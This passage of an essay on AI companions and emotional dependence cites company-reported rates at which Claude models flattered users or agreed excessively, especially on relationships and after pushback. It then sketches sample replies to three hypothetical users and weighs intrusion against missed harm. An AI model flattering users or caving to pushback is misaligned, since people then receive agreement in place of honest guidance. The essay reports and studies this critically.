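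The 2026 study of personal guidance is more useful for judging Claude's replies. It found flattery or excessive agreement in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships. Across all topics, the rate was 18% when users objected to what Claude had said. When a user defends her companion against her sister, both the topic and the pushback are of the kind that most often made Claude too agreeable. Anthropic wrote new training scenarios based on these cases, and reports that Claude Opus 4.7 flattered people half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships, but says it doesn't know how much of the improvement came from the new training.

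Training a model to disagree more can make it less warm. In an account of its safeguards, Anthropic describes giving its models old conversations in which earlier versions of Claude may have been flattering people. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected course 10% of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 37% of the time. Anthropic attributes the difference to a trade-off with warmth. It had trained Haiku to push back more, and its testers sometimes found this excessive. In the same account, Anthropic describes a program that scans chats for signs of suicide risk and shows a banner with helplines. It reports detailed tests for suicide, self-harm, flattery and delusions, but none for emotional dependence.

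Later results come from system cards, the safety reports that Anthropic publishes with its models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports performance broadly comparable to that of Opus 5 on evaluations including user wellbeing. In July, Anthropic had called Opus 5 comparable to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes results on a similar set of tests as mixed compared with Mythos 5. These summaries reveal little about dependence because they cover several topics at once and compare each model with an older one. They also predate Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Announcements* lists as released on 9 November 2026.

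The two companies reported all of these results themselves. Each chose the conversations, defined a good reply and decided what to publish, and language models did much of the grading. The figures may still be accurate, and some are unflattering, but outside researchers can't easily check them. Neither company has reported asking users months later whether they were glad of the help.

### Three replies

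An assistant that remembers earlier conversations could answer each of the three adults differently.

One night the widower writes that he burnt his late wife's fish pie, and that he doesn't know how he'd manage the nights without these chats. A reply might be:

> It's good that the nights are easier. Fish pie is hard to get right, so how did she do it? And are you going to own up to this one on Thursday?

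This gives him what he came for. It mentions his friends because they are part of his life, without suggesting that he ought to be with them now. If he hadn't mentioned them for months, the assistant could ask whether they still met on Thursdays.

The office worker is an hour into a conversation about her manager. In the spring she asked for help stopping after twenty minutes.

> You asked me to help you keep this to twenty minutes, and it's been an hour. Shall we stop there for tonight? You can change the limit in the morning if you'd like.

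The assistant is acting on her wish, so it doesn't have to decide whether an hour is too much. It doesn't give advice about sleep, and it doesn't hint at something interesting for tomorrow, because that might bring her back for the wrong reason. It should believe her if she says tonight is an exception, but if she says so every night for two weeks, it could ask whether she still wants the limit.

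The housebound man writes that nobody has visited for three weeks, but he doesn't mind because he has the companion.

> Three weeks is a long time. I can keep you company here, but I can't come round. Some charities will ring you every week for a chat. Shall I look for one that covers your area, or would you rather get on with the crossword?

Telling him that he deserves human connection would be useless, since he already knows that and has no way of getting it. A specific offer might help, and he could easily decline it. If he does, the assistant should drop the subject, and perhaps raise it again in a month or two if he seems lonelier.

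An assistant without memory might not be able to tell the widower from the housebound man. Either could write, "You're the only one I talk to at night." A lecture about isolation would insult the widower, and a cheerful change of subject might fail the housebound man. A sensible reply would say something kind about the nights and ask who he sees during the day. A friend would ask the same question, and it does no harm if he already has regular company.

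### Intruding on one user or missing another

No assistant can avoid both kinds of mistake. It will fail the worker if it never raises the subject and pester the widower if it always does. How much evidence it should have before acting depends on what it plans to do.

The hypothetical detector flagged 135 dependent users and 4,990 others. If a response helped every dependent user and harmed all the others, the average benefit would have to be at least 37 times the average harm for the response to do more good than harm. If half of the dependent users endorsed their dependence, and so were harmed too, the average benefit would have to be about 75 times the average harm.

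A light question could meet that standard, because it takes a contented user a few seconds to answer. Ending every conversation after an hour probably couldn't, since thousands of people would lose an evening's comfort or a piece of work. An assistant has a much stronger reason to step in when a user has said that she wants to stop. If it reminds the worker of her limit, it is no longer guessing from a rare pattern, and she loses very little even if she has changed her mind.

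Small harms also add up. One question about his friends won't bother the widower, but if the chatbot asked it every night, he would feel treated as though something were wrong with him. He might stop mentioning his bad nights, and the chatbot would then have less information about him. Each time he answers, it should become less likely to ask again.

Missing a real harm can be much worse than annoying someone. A woman who loses most of her friends over three years has lost more than the widower would in a year of tactless questions. But that kind of harm develops slowly, so an assistant that remembers past conversations doesn't have to catch it in a single one. If the signs are real, they will probably come up again next week, when the assistant will have better grounds for speaking. The exception is danger to life, where waiting a week for better evidence could be fatal.

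An assistant without memory never gets that second chance. The company could let users choose in advance what they want it to notice, instead of making it more suspicious of everyone, which would be a poor remedy. The worker could ask for a reminder at twenty minutes, and the widower could ask it either to speak up if he stops mentioning his friends or to leave him alone. The company would have to store only that instruction, which the user would have written.
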